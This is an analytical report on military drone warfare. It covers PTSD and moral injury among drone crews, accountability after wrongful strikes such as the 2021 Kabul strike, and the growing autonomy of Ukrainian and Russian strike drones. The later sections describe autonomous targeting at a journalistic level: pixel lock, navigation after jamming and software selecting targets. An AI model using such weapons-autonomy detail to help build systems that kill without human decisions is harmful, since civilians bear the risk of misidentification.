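Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can follow exposure to death, serious injury or the threat of either. People with PTSD relive the event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge. Whether drone crews have more PTSD than others depends on which group they are compared with.

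*Drone Personnel* (2017), an article in a philosophy journal, reports two American studies that compared drone pilots with pilots of crewed aircraft. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) surveyed Air Force drone crews and compared the results with published rates for troops returning from deployment. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used the medical records of nearly all enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014.

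| Who was studied | What the researchers counted | Drone crews | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 709 Air Force drone pilots (*Drone Personnel*) | Any mental health diagnosis or counselling, 2003–2011 | 1 in 12 | Pilots of crewed aircraft: no significant difference |
| 670 drone crew (*Drone Personnel*) | High risk of PTSD on a questionnaire | 5% | 751 pilots of crewed aircraft: 1% |
| 1,084 Air Force drone crew (Chappelle and colleagues) | Symptoms that meet the criteria for PTSD | 4.3% | Troops back from deployment: 10–18% |
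| 2,856 Army drone operators (Nelson and colleagues) | PTSD diagnosis | 3.26% | Other enlisted soldiers: 6.87% |

Drone crews seem to have less PTSD than soldiers who have been in ground combat, and about as much as other pilots or somewhat more. Studies from other countries are small or give little detail, but their results are similar. *Mental Health in Australian Defence Force Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Operators in Afghanistan* (Wallace, Moss and colleagues, 2021) found slightly lower rates of distress among drone operators than among other Australians who had deployed to the Middle East. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found that 41 Israeli operators had average depression and anxiety scores below the level for a diagnosis.

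Army drone operators were younger than other soldiers and less likely to have been in combat. After Nelson and colleagues adjusted for such differences, an operator's risk of a PTSD diagnosis was still 34 per cent lower. But the group included people who flew unarmed reconnaissance drones, so many may never have taken part in a strike.

Some cases of PTSD also go undiagnosed. Fewer than 1 per cent of Air Force drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis in their medical records, yet 4.3 per cent reported matching symptoms in an anonymous survey. Pilots have a reason to avoid a doctor who could stop them flying. But only 49 per cent of crew members answered the survey, and those who didn't may have been in better or much worse health.

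*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds that some operators may not qualify for a PTSD diagnosis because they were never in danger themselves. That shouldn't exclude most crews, because the current American diagnostic manual accepts repeated exposure through a screen if it is part of the job. The review argues more convincingly that many crews may suffer from moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame of having done, or failed to prevent, something they believe was wrong. A PTSD questionnaire only partly captures this.

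The limited evidence is consistent with this. *By the Numbers* (Center for Deployment Psychology, 2019) describes a later survey of 715 Air Force crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event on the job. The survey found that 6.15 per cent met the criteria for PTSD, and that symptoms were more likely among those who had seen more bystanders die or who felt partly responsible for a bystander's death.

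Nobody has a reliable rate for moral injury in drone crews, but Congress has ordered a Pentagon study to produce one. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the study will cover post-traumatic stress, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury among drone operators and analysts. Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) reported that the order became law with the 2026 defence budget.

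### From distress to decisions

Whether a crew is distressed doesn't show whether it made good decisions or killed the wrong people. None of the health studies measured whether distressed crews made more mistakes.

Distress could plausibly make a crew's judgment better or worse. Someone who dreads killing may look harder for a reason to hold fire, which protects civilians but could leave soldiers without help. Exhaustion probably just makes judgment worse. Chappelle and colleagues found that crew members who worked more than 50 hours a week were more likely to have symptoms of PTSD, and tired people are generally worse at watching a screen for hours. Commanders could fix the exhaustion without moving crews closer to the fighting.

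Crews' attachment to friendly troops may affect their decisions more than either. Campo's interviewees reacted most strongly to danger to soldiers they had usually never met. Blair, a former gunship and Predator pilot, and House, a counsellor to drone crews, write that going through something is quite different from watching someone you care about go through it. One of Lee's interviewees was at ease with killing an insurgent because it might save an allied soldier.

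The geographer Derek Gregory attributes drone errors to this attachment. Crews often say that they are 18 inches from the battlefield, the distance from eye to screen. Gregory argues that the video and the constant contact with troops draw the crew so far into the soldiers' situation that almost anything an Afghan does nearby looks hostile. On this view, "proximity not distance becomes the problem". This explanation fits Uruzgan better than the theory that crews are as indifferent as video gamers, because that crew cared a great deal about the soldiers but gave very little thought to other explanations for what it saw.

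It also undermines the prediction that remote crews will judge calmly when troops are in danger, which is when crews most often shoot back. A remote crew has no fear for itself, but it can take on the troops' fear while seeing less of the ground than they do. When only the drone is under fire, the crew is free of that pressure and has the best chance of judging as calmly as Arkin hopes. Such cases have been too rare for anyone to test this.

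### Which mistakes come from distance?

One way to tell whether distance caused a mistake is to ask whether the same crew would have avoided it in a cockpit above the same target, with the same camera, orders and information.

Signal delay and broken links both pass this test. Delay, for example, can deprive the sensor operator of the last chance to steer a missile away from someone. But these errors happen mostly in the last seconds before impact or when the connection fails, and they can't explain why a crew chose the wrong target.

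Crews' poor information is mostly not a result of working remotely. The pilot of a jet also identifies people through a zoomed-in camera from several kilometres up, and has less time to look. A pilot on board can also glance outside, but that helps with finding a missile launcher and hardly with telling a spade from a rifle. Working remotely does contribute when people are spread across several bases and have to share what they know by chat and radio. At Uruzgan, though, the screeners' doubts reached the crew, and the pilot didn't pass them on.

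Lewis thinks misidentification probably causes most civilian casualty incidents. In one of his examples, US forces mistook men digging drainage ditches for insurgents burying a bomb. In another, they assumed everyone close to a fight was taking part in it. Soldiers on foot and pilots in cockpits make these mistakes too. These errors come from what people expect to see, so a sharper camera won't necessarily help, because a crew may see the ditch-digger clearly and still think he is burying a bomb.

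Remote crews also come under pressure, either from the need to protect troops or from a warning that an attack is imminent. But they are able to wait more often than people under fire. Campo's 22 crew members did wait, while the crew at Uruzgan had more than three hours and used them to gather reasons to attack.

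## Who answers for a wrongful strike?

When a drone strike kills civilians by mistake, usually nobody is prosecuted, and often nobody is even reprimanded. Criminal law mostly punishes people who meant to kill civilians or didn't care whether they did, and most crews believe they are attacking an enemy. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon apologised but disciplined no one.

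### Four kinds of accountability

Criminal liability depends on what an individual did and knew. Russell's *Command and Consequence* explains that in American military law an unlawful killing is murder, and that people who order or assist it can be liable along with the person who fires. A pilot can plead that a superior ordered the attack only if the pilot didn't know the order was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense wouldn't have known either. The prosecution must also prove the accused's state of mind. For example, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, makes it a war crime to attack civilians intentionally. American military law has lesser offences for killing through carelessness.

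Command responsibility makes a commander liable for crimes that subordinates committed. Drake names it as the rule for officers in charge of US Air Force drone crews. Its best-known precedent is the case of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom an American military commission sentenced to death in 1945 for failing to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines. Today, a prosecutor must show that the commander had effective control over the troops, knew or should have known about their crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine seldom applies to a mistaken drone strike, because the crew must have committed a crime. A commander who personally approved an unlawful strike can be charged directly with ordering it.

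Under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for its armed forces even if no individual is guilty, so victims need to show only that those forces broke an international obligation. The state then owes reparation, though victims often can't find a court that will hear them. Governments sometimes pay families *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting they owe anything.

Even a claim against a state can fail if the strike was an honest mistake. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan called in American jets to bomb two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, and the strike killed many civilians. Relatives sued Germany. Its Federal Constitutional Court (2020) wrote that people can have a right to compensation when a state violates their fundamental rights, but it accepted a lower court's finding that the colonel had breached no official duty.

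Administrative discipline is the easiest to impose. A superior can reprimand officers, remove them from their posts or block their promotion for doing the job badly, whether or not they broke the law. Several officers received reprimands after the Uruzgan strike of 2010.

| | Who answers | What someone must show | Does an honest and reasonable mistake excuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal liability | Whoever fired, ordered the strike or assisted | An unlawful killing and a guilty state of mind | Usually |
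| Command responsibility | The commander | A crime by subordinates that the commander culpably failed to prevent or punish | Usually, because the subordinates committed no crime |
| State responsibility | The state | A breach of an international obligation | Often, because attackers must take only feasible precautions |
| Administrative discipline | Anyone involved | Poor work or a broken procedure | Not necessarily |

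### When a mistake is a crime

Suppose a crew watches a man load heavy containers into a car, takes them for explosives and kills him. The containers held water.

If the crew checked everything it could and had good intelligence on that car, it probably committed no crime. If it ignored a second video feed that showed the man filling the containers from a tap, it still didn't intentionally attack a civilian, because it believed he was a fighter. An American court-martial could consider a charge of negligent homicide instead. If the crew suspected that the containers held water and fired anyway, it was reckless, which was enough for a war crime at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. If it knew they held water, it committed murder. The man's family would see the same burnt car in every case, so they would need an investigation to learn which of these had happened.

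What counts as reasonable also depends on what the crew was protecting. Haste is a much better excuse for killing the wrong person if soldiers were in danger than if only the aircraft was.

Individual blame is harder to assign when many people contribute to a decision. Suppose five people must each make a correct judgment for a strike to hit the right target, and each is right 90 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will be right in 59 per cent of strikes (0.9⁵). The other 41 per cent will involve at least one error, even though each person is wrong only 10 per cent of the time.

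Real chains should do better than this because people can catch one another's errors, but they catch fewer if they all start out expecting to see the same thing, as they did in Kabul.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, while American forces were evacuating people from Kabul airport, the Afghan branch of Islamic State attacked one of the gates, killing 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, described what followed at a press briefing on 17 September (transcript in U.S. Central Command, 2021).

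In the 36 hours before the drone strike, commanders received more than 60 intelligence reports of imminent threats, several of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six Reapers were watching a compound that the Americans linked to Islamic State, and at 8:52 a.m. on the 29th a white Corolla stopped there. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for the American aid organisation Nutrition and Education International. An American strike cell followed him for the next eight hours. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* places the cell in Qatar.

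Ahmadi picked up passengers and drove to his employer's office, where three men unloaded bags and jugs. At about the same time, an intelligence report came in that an Islamic State cell leader in the city was dropping off supplies. In the afternoon, several men loaded the car with things the team took for explosives. Ahmadi dropped off his passengers and at 4:51 p.m. backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had come all day. The team reported one man in the car and one beside it, and believed no civilians were there. A Hellfire missile hit the car two minutes later.

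The courtyard was at Ahmadi's home. CIVIC (2021), an organisation that campaigns for civilians in war, listed the dead: Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin aged 30 and five other children, including Hayat, who was two.

The commander of the strike cell held engagement authority and classed the strike as self-defence. It was meant to protect the people at the airport, not a drone. McKenzie insisted that it was "not a rushed strike", but he also told reporters the threat had left no time to study the normal routine of the people at the target. Both statements can be true, because the team had eight hours to follow a car but only about two minutes to work out who was in the courtyard where it stopped.

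Central Command acknowledged within about six hours that civilians might have died. But commanders maintained that they had destroyed a car bomb, citing a second, larger explosion after the missile hit. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called the strike "righteous".

Reporters from The New York Times then interviewed Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues and obtained security camera footage from his office that showed him filling containers with water. Weapons experts who examined pictures of the courtyard for the newspaper saw no sign of a second large blast. The Times published its findings on 10 September. A week later McKenzie called the strike a mistake, apologised, and said his investigators had used some of the newspaper's work. They now thought a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the fireball.

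McKenzie said the Americans had been right about the first compound, because somebody fired rockets at the airport from there the next day. That explains why they followed the car, but not why they didn't change their minds after watching eight hours of ordinary errands.

### A mistake with nobody at fault

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the case. His team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), and studied the video, the intelligence and the strike team's communications. On 3 November he announced that he had found no violation of law. He blamed the deaths on "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes.

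Overt Defense's *No Disciplinary Measures Recommended Over Mistaken Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) reported that Said thought it had been "not unreasonable" to link the car to Islamic State, given the intelligence at the time. He also found evidence in the video of children at the site two minutes before the launch. Kaufman and Liebermann's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* reported his view that the strike team could not see this evidence at the time. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people and said none of them had been criminally negligent.

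He recommended no discipline but left the decision to commanders, according to The Hill's *Pentagon review finds no criminal negligence in Afghan drone strike*. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked McKenzie and the head of Special Operations Command for advice. Neither recommended punishing anyone, and Austin agreed in December. His spokesman, John Kirby, told reporters that there was "not a strong enough case to be made for personal accountability", as quoted in SBS's *No US troops to be punished over Kabul drone strike*. McKenzie was not a neutral adviser, because in September he had declared himself "fully responsible" for the strike.

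Steven Kwon, the head of Ahmadi's aid organisation, issued a joint response with the American Civil Liberties Union. He asked how there could have been a mistake if nobody had acted wrongly. CIVIC said the deaths followed twenty years of repeated mistakes and wanted the government to change its rules on lethal force.

Said's conclusion about criminal law is plausible. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone in the strike cell knew children were there, and the fear of another bomb was well founded. But the military can discipline people who haven't committed a crime, so some of those involved may still have deserved a reprimand. Kirby said, in effect, that the process failed, but particular officers designed and supervised that process.

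A better argument for leniency is that people who expect punishment for honest errors tend to hide them, so an organisation may learn more if it doesn't punish them. Civil aviation works partly on this principle. But airline investigators publish what went wrong, whereas the Pentagon classified Said's report to protect intelligence sources and methods, and gave the public a fact sheet.

### What the recordings can show

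A drone strike leaves far better evidence than a firefight. The camera records what the crew could see, the chat logs preserve what analysts typed, and voice recordings capture what the pilot passed on. An investigator can line these up minute by minute to find out whether a warning existed, who received it and what they did with it. The records can also show what people were thinking, which is normally the hardest thing to prove about a killing. For example, if a pilot typed "child by the car", the message would be strong evidence that the pilot believed a child was there.

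Old footage can also correct an old finding. US Africa Command had acknowledged that an air strike near El Burr, Somalia, on 1 April 2018 killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups sent in new information, the command examined the footage again with newer methods and interviewed more people. It concluded that the strike had also killed a teenage boy, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025. (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" for the Department of Defense.)

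Video can mislead investigators too. An investigator who knows that a child died will look for the child, pausing and replaying the footage, but the crew saw the scene once, at full speed. To be fair, investigators have to ask what a careful person would have noticed at the time. Video also cannot show who someone was, however many Reapers are filming. Ahmadi's colleagues could have cleared him in minutes.

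Investigators don't always interview witnesses. The Department of War says three strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed 153 civilians. Because the area was contested, the units involved did not interview witnesses or visit the sites. They relied on intelligence, imagery and public sources. The department decided not to pay the families in any of the three cases.

Recordings are also of little use to people who can't get them. The New York Times had to sue Central Command for the Kabul records. It obtained the video in January 2022 and a partly redacted version of the military's first investigation a year later. Those documents showed that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike, and within three hours had assessed that at least three children were dead. Commanders kept publicly defending the strike for more than two weeks.

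Secrecy can even hide what kind of aircraft fired. On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that officials accused of carrying drugs, and killed all 11 people aboard. Two survived the first attack and clung to the wreckage for about 45 minutes until Admiral Frank Bradley ordered another, according to The Intercept's *Boat Strike Survivors Clung to Wreckage for Some 45 Minutes* (2025). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the military to destroy the boat and its cargo and kill the smugglers, and Bradley was acting on that order, according to an article archived by Airwars, a British monitoring group. Pigliucci, FitzGerald and Drenon (2025) reported that lawmakers who questioned Bradley behind closed doors said he denied that Hegseth had told him to "kill them all".

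The Intercept's *U.S. Attacked Boat Near Venezuela Multiple Times to Kill Survivors* (2025) described these as drone strikes. But Savage, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) reported in *U.S. Attacked Boat With Aircraft That Looked Like a Civilian Plane* that the first attack came from a secret aircraft with its weapons hidden in the fuselage. Nobody has established that a drone fired, so the case can't count as evidence about remote crews. The Pentagon's watchdog announced a review of the boat strikes in May 2026, and the campaign group American Oversight has sued for the records.

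### Ramstein and the states that help

A state that knowingly helps another state to break international law can be responsible for that help. Drone strikes often depend on help from other states, because the crew, the satellite relay and the aircraft may be in three different countries. The United States used a relay station at its air base in Ramstein, in western Germany, for strikes in Yemen (*Top German Court Allows US Air Base Facility to Support Drone Attacks*, 2025).

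In 2012 an American drone strike in the Yemeni village of Khashamir killed relatives of the bin Ali Jaber family. The family sued in the United States, but the court declined to examine whether the strike was legal because it considered that a political question, according to the ICRC's *Germany, Germany’s Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen*. They also sued Germany, arguing that they still lived under threat of drone strikes and that the German constitution, which protects the right to life, obliged the government to act. They did not ask the German courts to punish anyone for the deaths.

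They won in 2019, when a court in Münster ordered the government to take appropriate measures to ensure that American use of Ramstein for strikes in Yemen complied with international law. GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) recounts that the court saw important "factual indications" that past strikes had broken that law. A higher court reversed the decision in 2020 because it considered Germany's diplomatic contacts with Washington sufficient.

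On 15 July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the family's complaint but accepted part of their argument. It held that Germany has a general mandate to protect basic human rights and the core rules of the law of armed conflict, even when the victims are abroad. According to the official summary, reprinted in the law journal note *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026), this mandate can become a concrete duty, provided that the danger has a sufficient connection to German state authority and there is a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate international law.

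The judges did not decide whether the relay station met the condition about German authority, according to osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge*. The family lost because the lower courts' findings did not show a serious risk of systematic violations.

The word "systematically" makes such a case very hard to win. A family could prove that one strike unlawfully killed its relatives and still lose, because it would have to show a pattern across many strikes. The best evidence of a pattern is in American files that the family can't see. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which supported the complaint, wrote in *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) that the court had "failed to send a strong signal".

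DW's *US drone war* (2025) presents the judgment more hopefully, as a sign that Germany still has some responsibility. That reading is fair, because a German government can no longer argue that killings abroad are never its concern under the constitution, and clear evidence of systematic violations could lead to a different result. But the court applied German constitutional law, so its ruling doesn't bind the other countries whose bases and intelligence make drone strikes possible.

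### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

In January 2022, a month after declining to punish anyone for the Kabul strike, Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian deaths. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, released that August, listed 133 actions. Commands would hire specialists and investigate incidents in a standard way, and a new database would hold the results. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required by law, would train people and study past mistakes. The plan also called for "red teams", staff whose job is to argue against a proposed target. In Kabul, a red team might have suggested other reasons for a man to have a car full of jugs.

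By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives and partly completed the other four, according to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's watchdog. Slow hiring and weak oversight had already delayed the plan. That month two senior officials proposed eliminating or drastically shrinking the centre. Hegseth announced no decision, but the work largely stopped. The Army ended funding for the database months before it was due to open. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that required the centre. The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre's staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, and that the centre was developing an AI assistant to speed up civilian harm assessments.

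Military commanders had opposed the cuts to the civilian protection programme. Hegseth offered them three choices: lose 65 per cent of the staff, keep a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine chose the first and two asked to keep everything, according to ProPublica's *Top commanders told Hegseth not to cut civilian protection program, poll showed*. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of attacking the wrong targets. It had 16 people working on civilian protection and said it needed at least nine, but it had only one when the Iran war began in February 2026.

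On the first day of that war, an American air strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*, from Sen. Reed's office, cites credible reports that at least 175 people died, most of them children. Early accounts of the investigation blamed outdated intelligence. Checking old intelligence about civilian sites is the kind of work the missing staff did, so the cuts may have contributed, but nobody has shown this.

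The watchdog concluded in May 2026 that the Pentagon may not be complying with the civilian harm policy that federal law requires it to have. A member of Congress went further, telling officials, "You are in violation of the law right now" (Army Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, 2026). The Pentagon's policy chief replied that reviews were under way and rejected the watchdog's call for a plan to ensure compliance. In August the department told Congress it had a strong record of obeying the law of war. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) called such language a facade.

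The programme may partly return. In April 2026 the same policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed restarting it with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of the original number. That is roughly the level most of the commanders had chosen a year earlier. ProPublica reported in August that the Pentagon was still considering the idea. In September, allied governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war. The United States had co-founded the group but sent no delegation, according to Allam and Rose (2026), *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*.

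## What changes when the aircraft can choose its own targets?

When a drone chooses its own target, the last human decision comes earlier, and nobody looks at the people the drone is about to hit. Few drones are known to work this way. In most of what news reports call AI attacks, a pilot picks the target and software only steers the drone into it. But on 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian investigators concluded that its software had been choosing the final target.

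### Six steps to an attack

A drone attack involves finding an object, identifying it, choosing to attack it, approving the attack, releasing the weapon and guiding it to impact. Software can do any of these steps while people do the rest, so you learn little about who decided to kill from hearing that a drone "uses AI".

| Step | Reaper with a Hellfire | FPV drone with terminal guidance | Ukrainian interceptor drone | Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia |
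|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Crew or troops | Pilot or a reconnaissance team | Software | Software, near a place people had picked |
| Identify | Crew and analysts | Pilot, sometimes with software's help | Pilot | Software |
| Choose | Crew or commander | Pilot or command post | Pilot | Software |
| Approve | Commander | Command post or pilot | Pilot | Whoever ordered the launch |
| Release | Pilot | Pilot, by flipping a switch | Pilot, by pressing a button | Whoever launched it |
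| Guide | Sensor operator, with a laser | Software | Software | Software |

The Lowdown Blog (2026), reprinting a New York Times report, describes a test of the interceptor, a drone that attacks other drones, against a decoy Shahed. The software detected the decoy long before the pilot could have and put a green square around it. The pilot flew closer until the shape was clear, set the software to follow it, and pressed a button to attack. Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that one company had automated 95 per cent of the interception process. That figure is less informative than it sounds, because the remaining 5 per cent may include the decision to attack.

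Identifying targets is the hardest step to hand over to software. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a Ukrainian module called ZIR that can distinguish infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and lock on to them from a kilometre away. But whether a target is lawful depends on more than its shape. A wounded soldier trying to surrender still looks like infantry, and a civilian car may be carrying fighters or a family.

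### When the link fails

Large remotely piloted aircraft follow a preset routine when they lose the link to their crew. Typically the aircraft flies to a chosen point, circles while it tries to reconnect, and then heads for base. It can't fire, because only the crew can release its weapons. The routine doesn't always work. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper over Afghanistan and had an F-15E shoot it down before it could leave the country.

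An ordinary FPV drone that loses its link usually crashes. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within 200 to 300 metres, so the link tends to fail during the final approach. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and the head of Ukraine's drone forces says Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones.

Jamming pushes designers towards autonomy because an operator can't control a drone once the link is lost. One widely used Ukrainian targeting system, VGI-9, has a "cruise control" that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has flown through the jamming. Long-range drones also have to navigate without satellite signals. They compare their camera images with stored satellite images, looking for roads, rivers and the shape of the land, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is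 integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

A designer can program a drone to respond to a lost link by abandoning the attack, finishing an attack the pilot has already approved, or looking for a target itself. The first two options leave the choice of target with a person, and they are enough if the pilot can see the target before the jamming starts. If jamming covers the whole area, the pilot can't find a target to approve, so the designer must either accept wasted drones or let the software search.

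Ukraine has suggested that its drones have sometimes done more than finish attacks that people had approved. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported that the drones used AI to "find and strike" their targets when they lost signal. Taken literally, that means software picked out the individual aircraft, although people had presumably already decided to attack aircraft.

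### Following a picture to impact

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack with terminal guidance, in which software flies only the last part of the route. A surveillance drone had detected signs of a Russian drone team in abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka. One pilot attacked twice with ordinary quadcopters, but Russian jammers stopped both attacks. Another pilot, called Lipa, then tried with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

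Lipa flew the drone until its camera showed the right side of a particular building. The navigator, Bober, checked the picture against a digital map and agreed that this was the target. Lipa then flipped a switch, and the Bumblebee guided itself as it dived. On the way down it lost contact with the crew, but it kept the building in view, corrected its heading and speed, and exploded against an outside wall. Nobody knows whether it hurt anyone.

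Many of these systems use a technique called pixel lock. The pilot places a cursor over part of the picture, and the software follows that patch from frame to frame while steering towards it. It doesn't need to identify what the patch shows. During a test of Underdog, a pixel-lock module from the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, the pilot turned the drone around and the cursor briefly gave him the option of locking onto the van he was sitting in. A module from another company, The Fourth Law, costs $50 to $100 and uses one algorithm to track the target, a second to fly the drone, and a neural network to keep redrawing the target's outline.

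Locking on from farther away protects better against jamming but leaves more time for something to go wrong. Underdog's early versions could fly the last 400 metres on their own, and by summer 2025 the distance was 2,000 metres. Assuming a speed of 20 metres per second, that is an increase from 20 seconds to 100. The pilot can still break off while the link holds, as NORDA's test pilot did repeatedly to spare the car he was chasing. But if the link fails, nobody can stop the attack, even if a bus pulls up beside the target a minute before impact.

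### Does it hit more often?

CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The figures come from interviews. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the technology. CSIS describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, but on its figures, the increase could be anywhere from 3.5 times (20 to 70 per cent) to eight times (10 to 80 per cent). It also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without help, so their gain would be much smaller, between 1.4 and 2.7 times.

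The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a more controlled test that followed in 2026, in which seven manufacturers each had up to three attempts to hit a moving, lightly armoured vehicle. The drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on from at least 500 metres away and hit the vehicle with the pilot's hands off the controls. Passing required two hits, and six of the seven manufacturers succeeded.

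| | How it got its figures | Pilot steers to impact | Software steers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, 2025 | Interviews with soldiers, officials and companies | 10–20%, or 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | 70–80% |
| Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026 | A test of seven manufacturers' systems | No comparison | Six of seven hit at least twice in up to three attempts |

The test is consistent with CSIS's figures but can't confirm them precisely. If every drone had a 70 per cent chance of hitting, each manufacturer would have a 78 per cent chance of passing, and we would expect five or six of the seven to pass. If the chance of hitting were 50 per cent, six or more would pass only about 6 per cent of the time. So the systems probably hit more often than they miss, at least against one vehicle on a test range.

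But technicians working with AI-guided weapons told The New York Times that they tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. A drone pilot named Bohdan, whose unit had tried AI targeting, called it "raw, unfinished tech" and told Euromaidan Press that it struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. These complaints can be true alongside the high hit rates, because the software may well do worse than a skilled pilot with a clear video feed but better than an average pilot who has just lost the feed.

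The Ukrainian armed forces are convinced of the value of AI guidance. The ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold during 2026. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. According to Trench Art, FPV drones got AI guidance on a large scale in 2025, and fixed-wing strike drones did in 2026.

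A hit rate measures how often drones reach the object the pilot locked on to. If the pilot has mistaken a farmer's truck for a military one, better guidance makes the farmer more likely to die.

### Drones that chose for themselves

The earliest reported case in Ukraine is hard to verify, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said publicly in June 2026 that ten drones had killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. The drones were reportedly in a "Terminator mode", in which they cut their communications, searched for targets and attacked without any human decision.

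Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reported that Ukraine bans drones from selecting human targets entirely on their own in the final stage, though officials have discussed relaxing the rule with defence companies. The ban may not be very firm, since CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. An expert interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* gave a practical reason for keeping a person involved, calling human control "more like a safety measure" because software had sometimes misidentified objects.

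The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better. Kramer (2026) reported in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it was supposed to find its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself. It hit a wall and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

Investigators inferred that there was no pilot because drones recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that included the fatal drone transmitted no radio signals. That doesn't prove that software chose the target, since a drone could use a camera and a computer only to navigate to fixed coordinates. The stronger evidence comes from the computer, a commercial Nvidia module that the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian experts said they could tell from its code what kinds of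 object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Reporters photographed modules inside two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) pointed out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Still, a researcher at CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

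The deaths are weak evidence of how well software distinguishes civilians from soldiers. People had sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and it then failed to avoid a wall. A human pilot with the same orders might have killed the same three people, or might have seen Bubynets running and turned away.

Fedorov said Ukraine has been testing similar systems in Russian-occupied Crimea, and nobody has reported deaths from those tests. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) considers a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within a few years. Kakissis (2026) reports in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that AI may take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

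### Uncrewed fighters

Several air forces are developing jet drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. A person gives the drones tasks, and software flies them. The US Air Force has two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, which first flew in August and October 2025 respectively. By February 2026 it was flying the YFQ-44A with an inert air-to-air missile, a step toward live firing.

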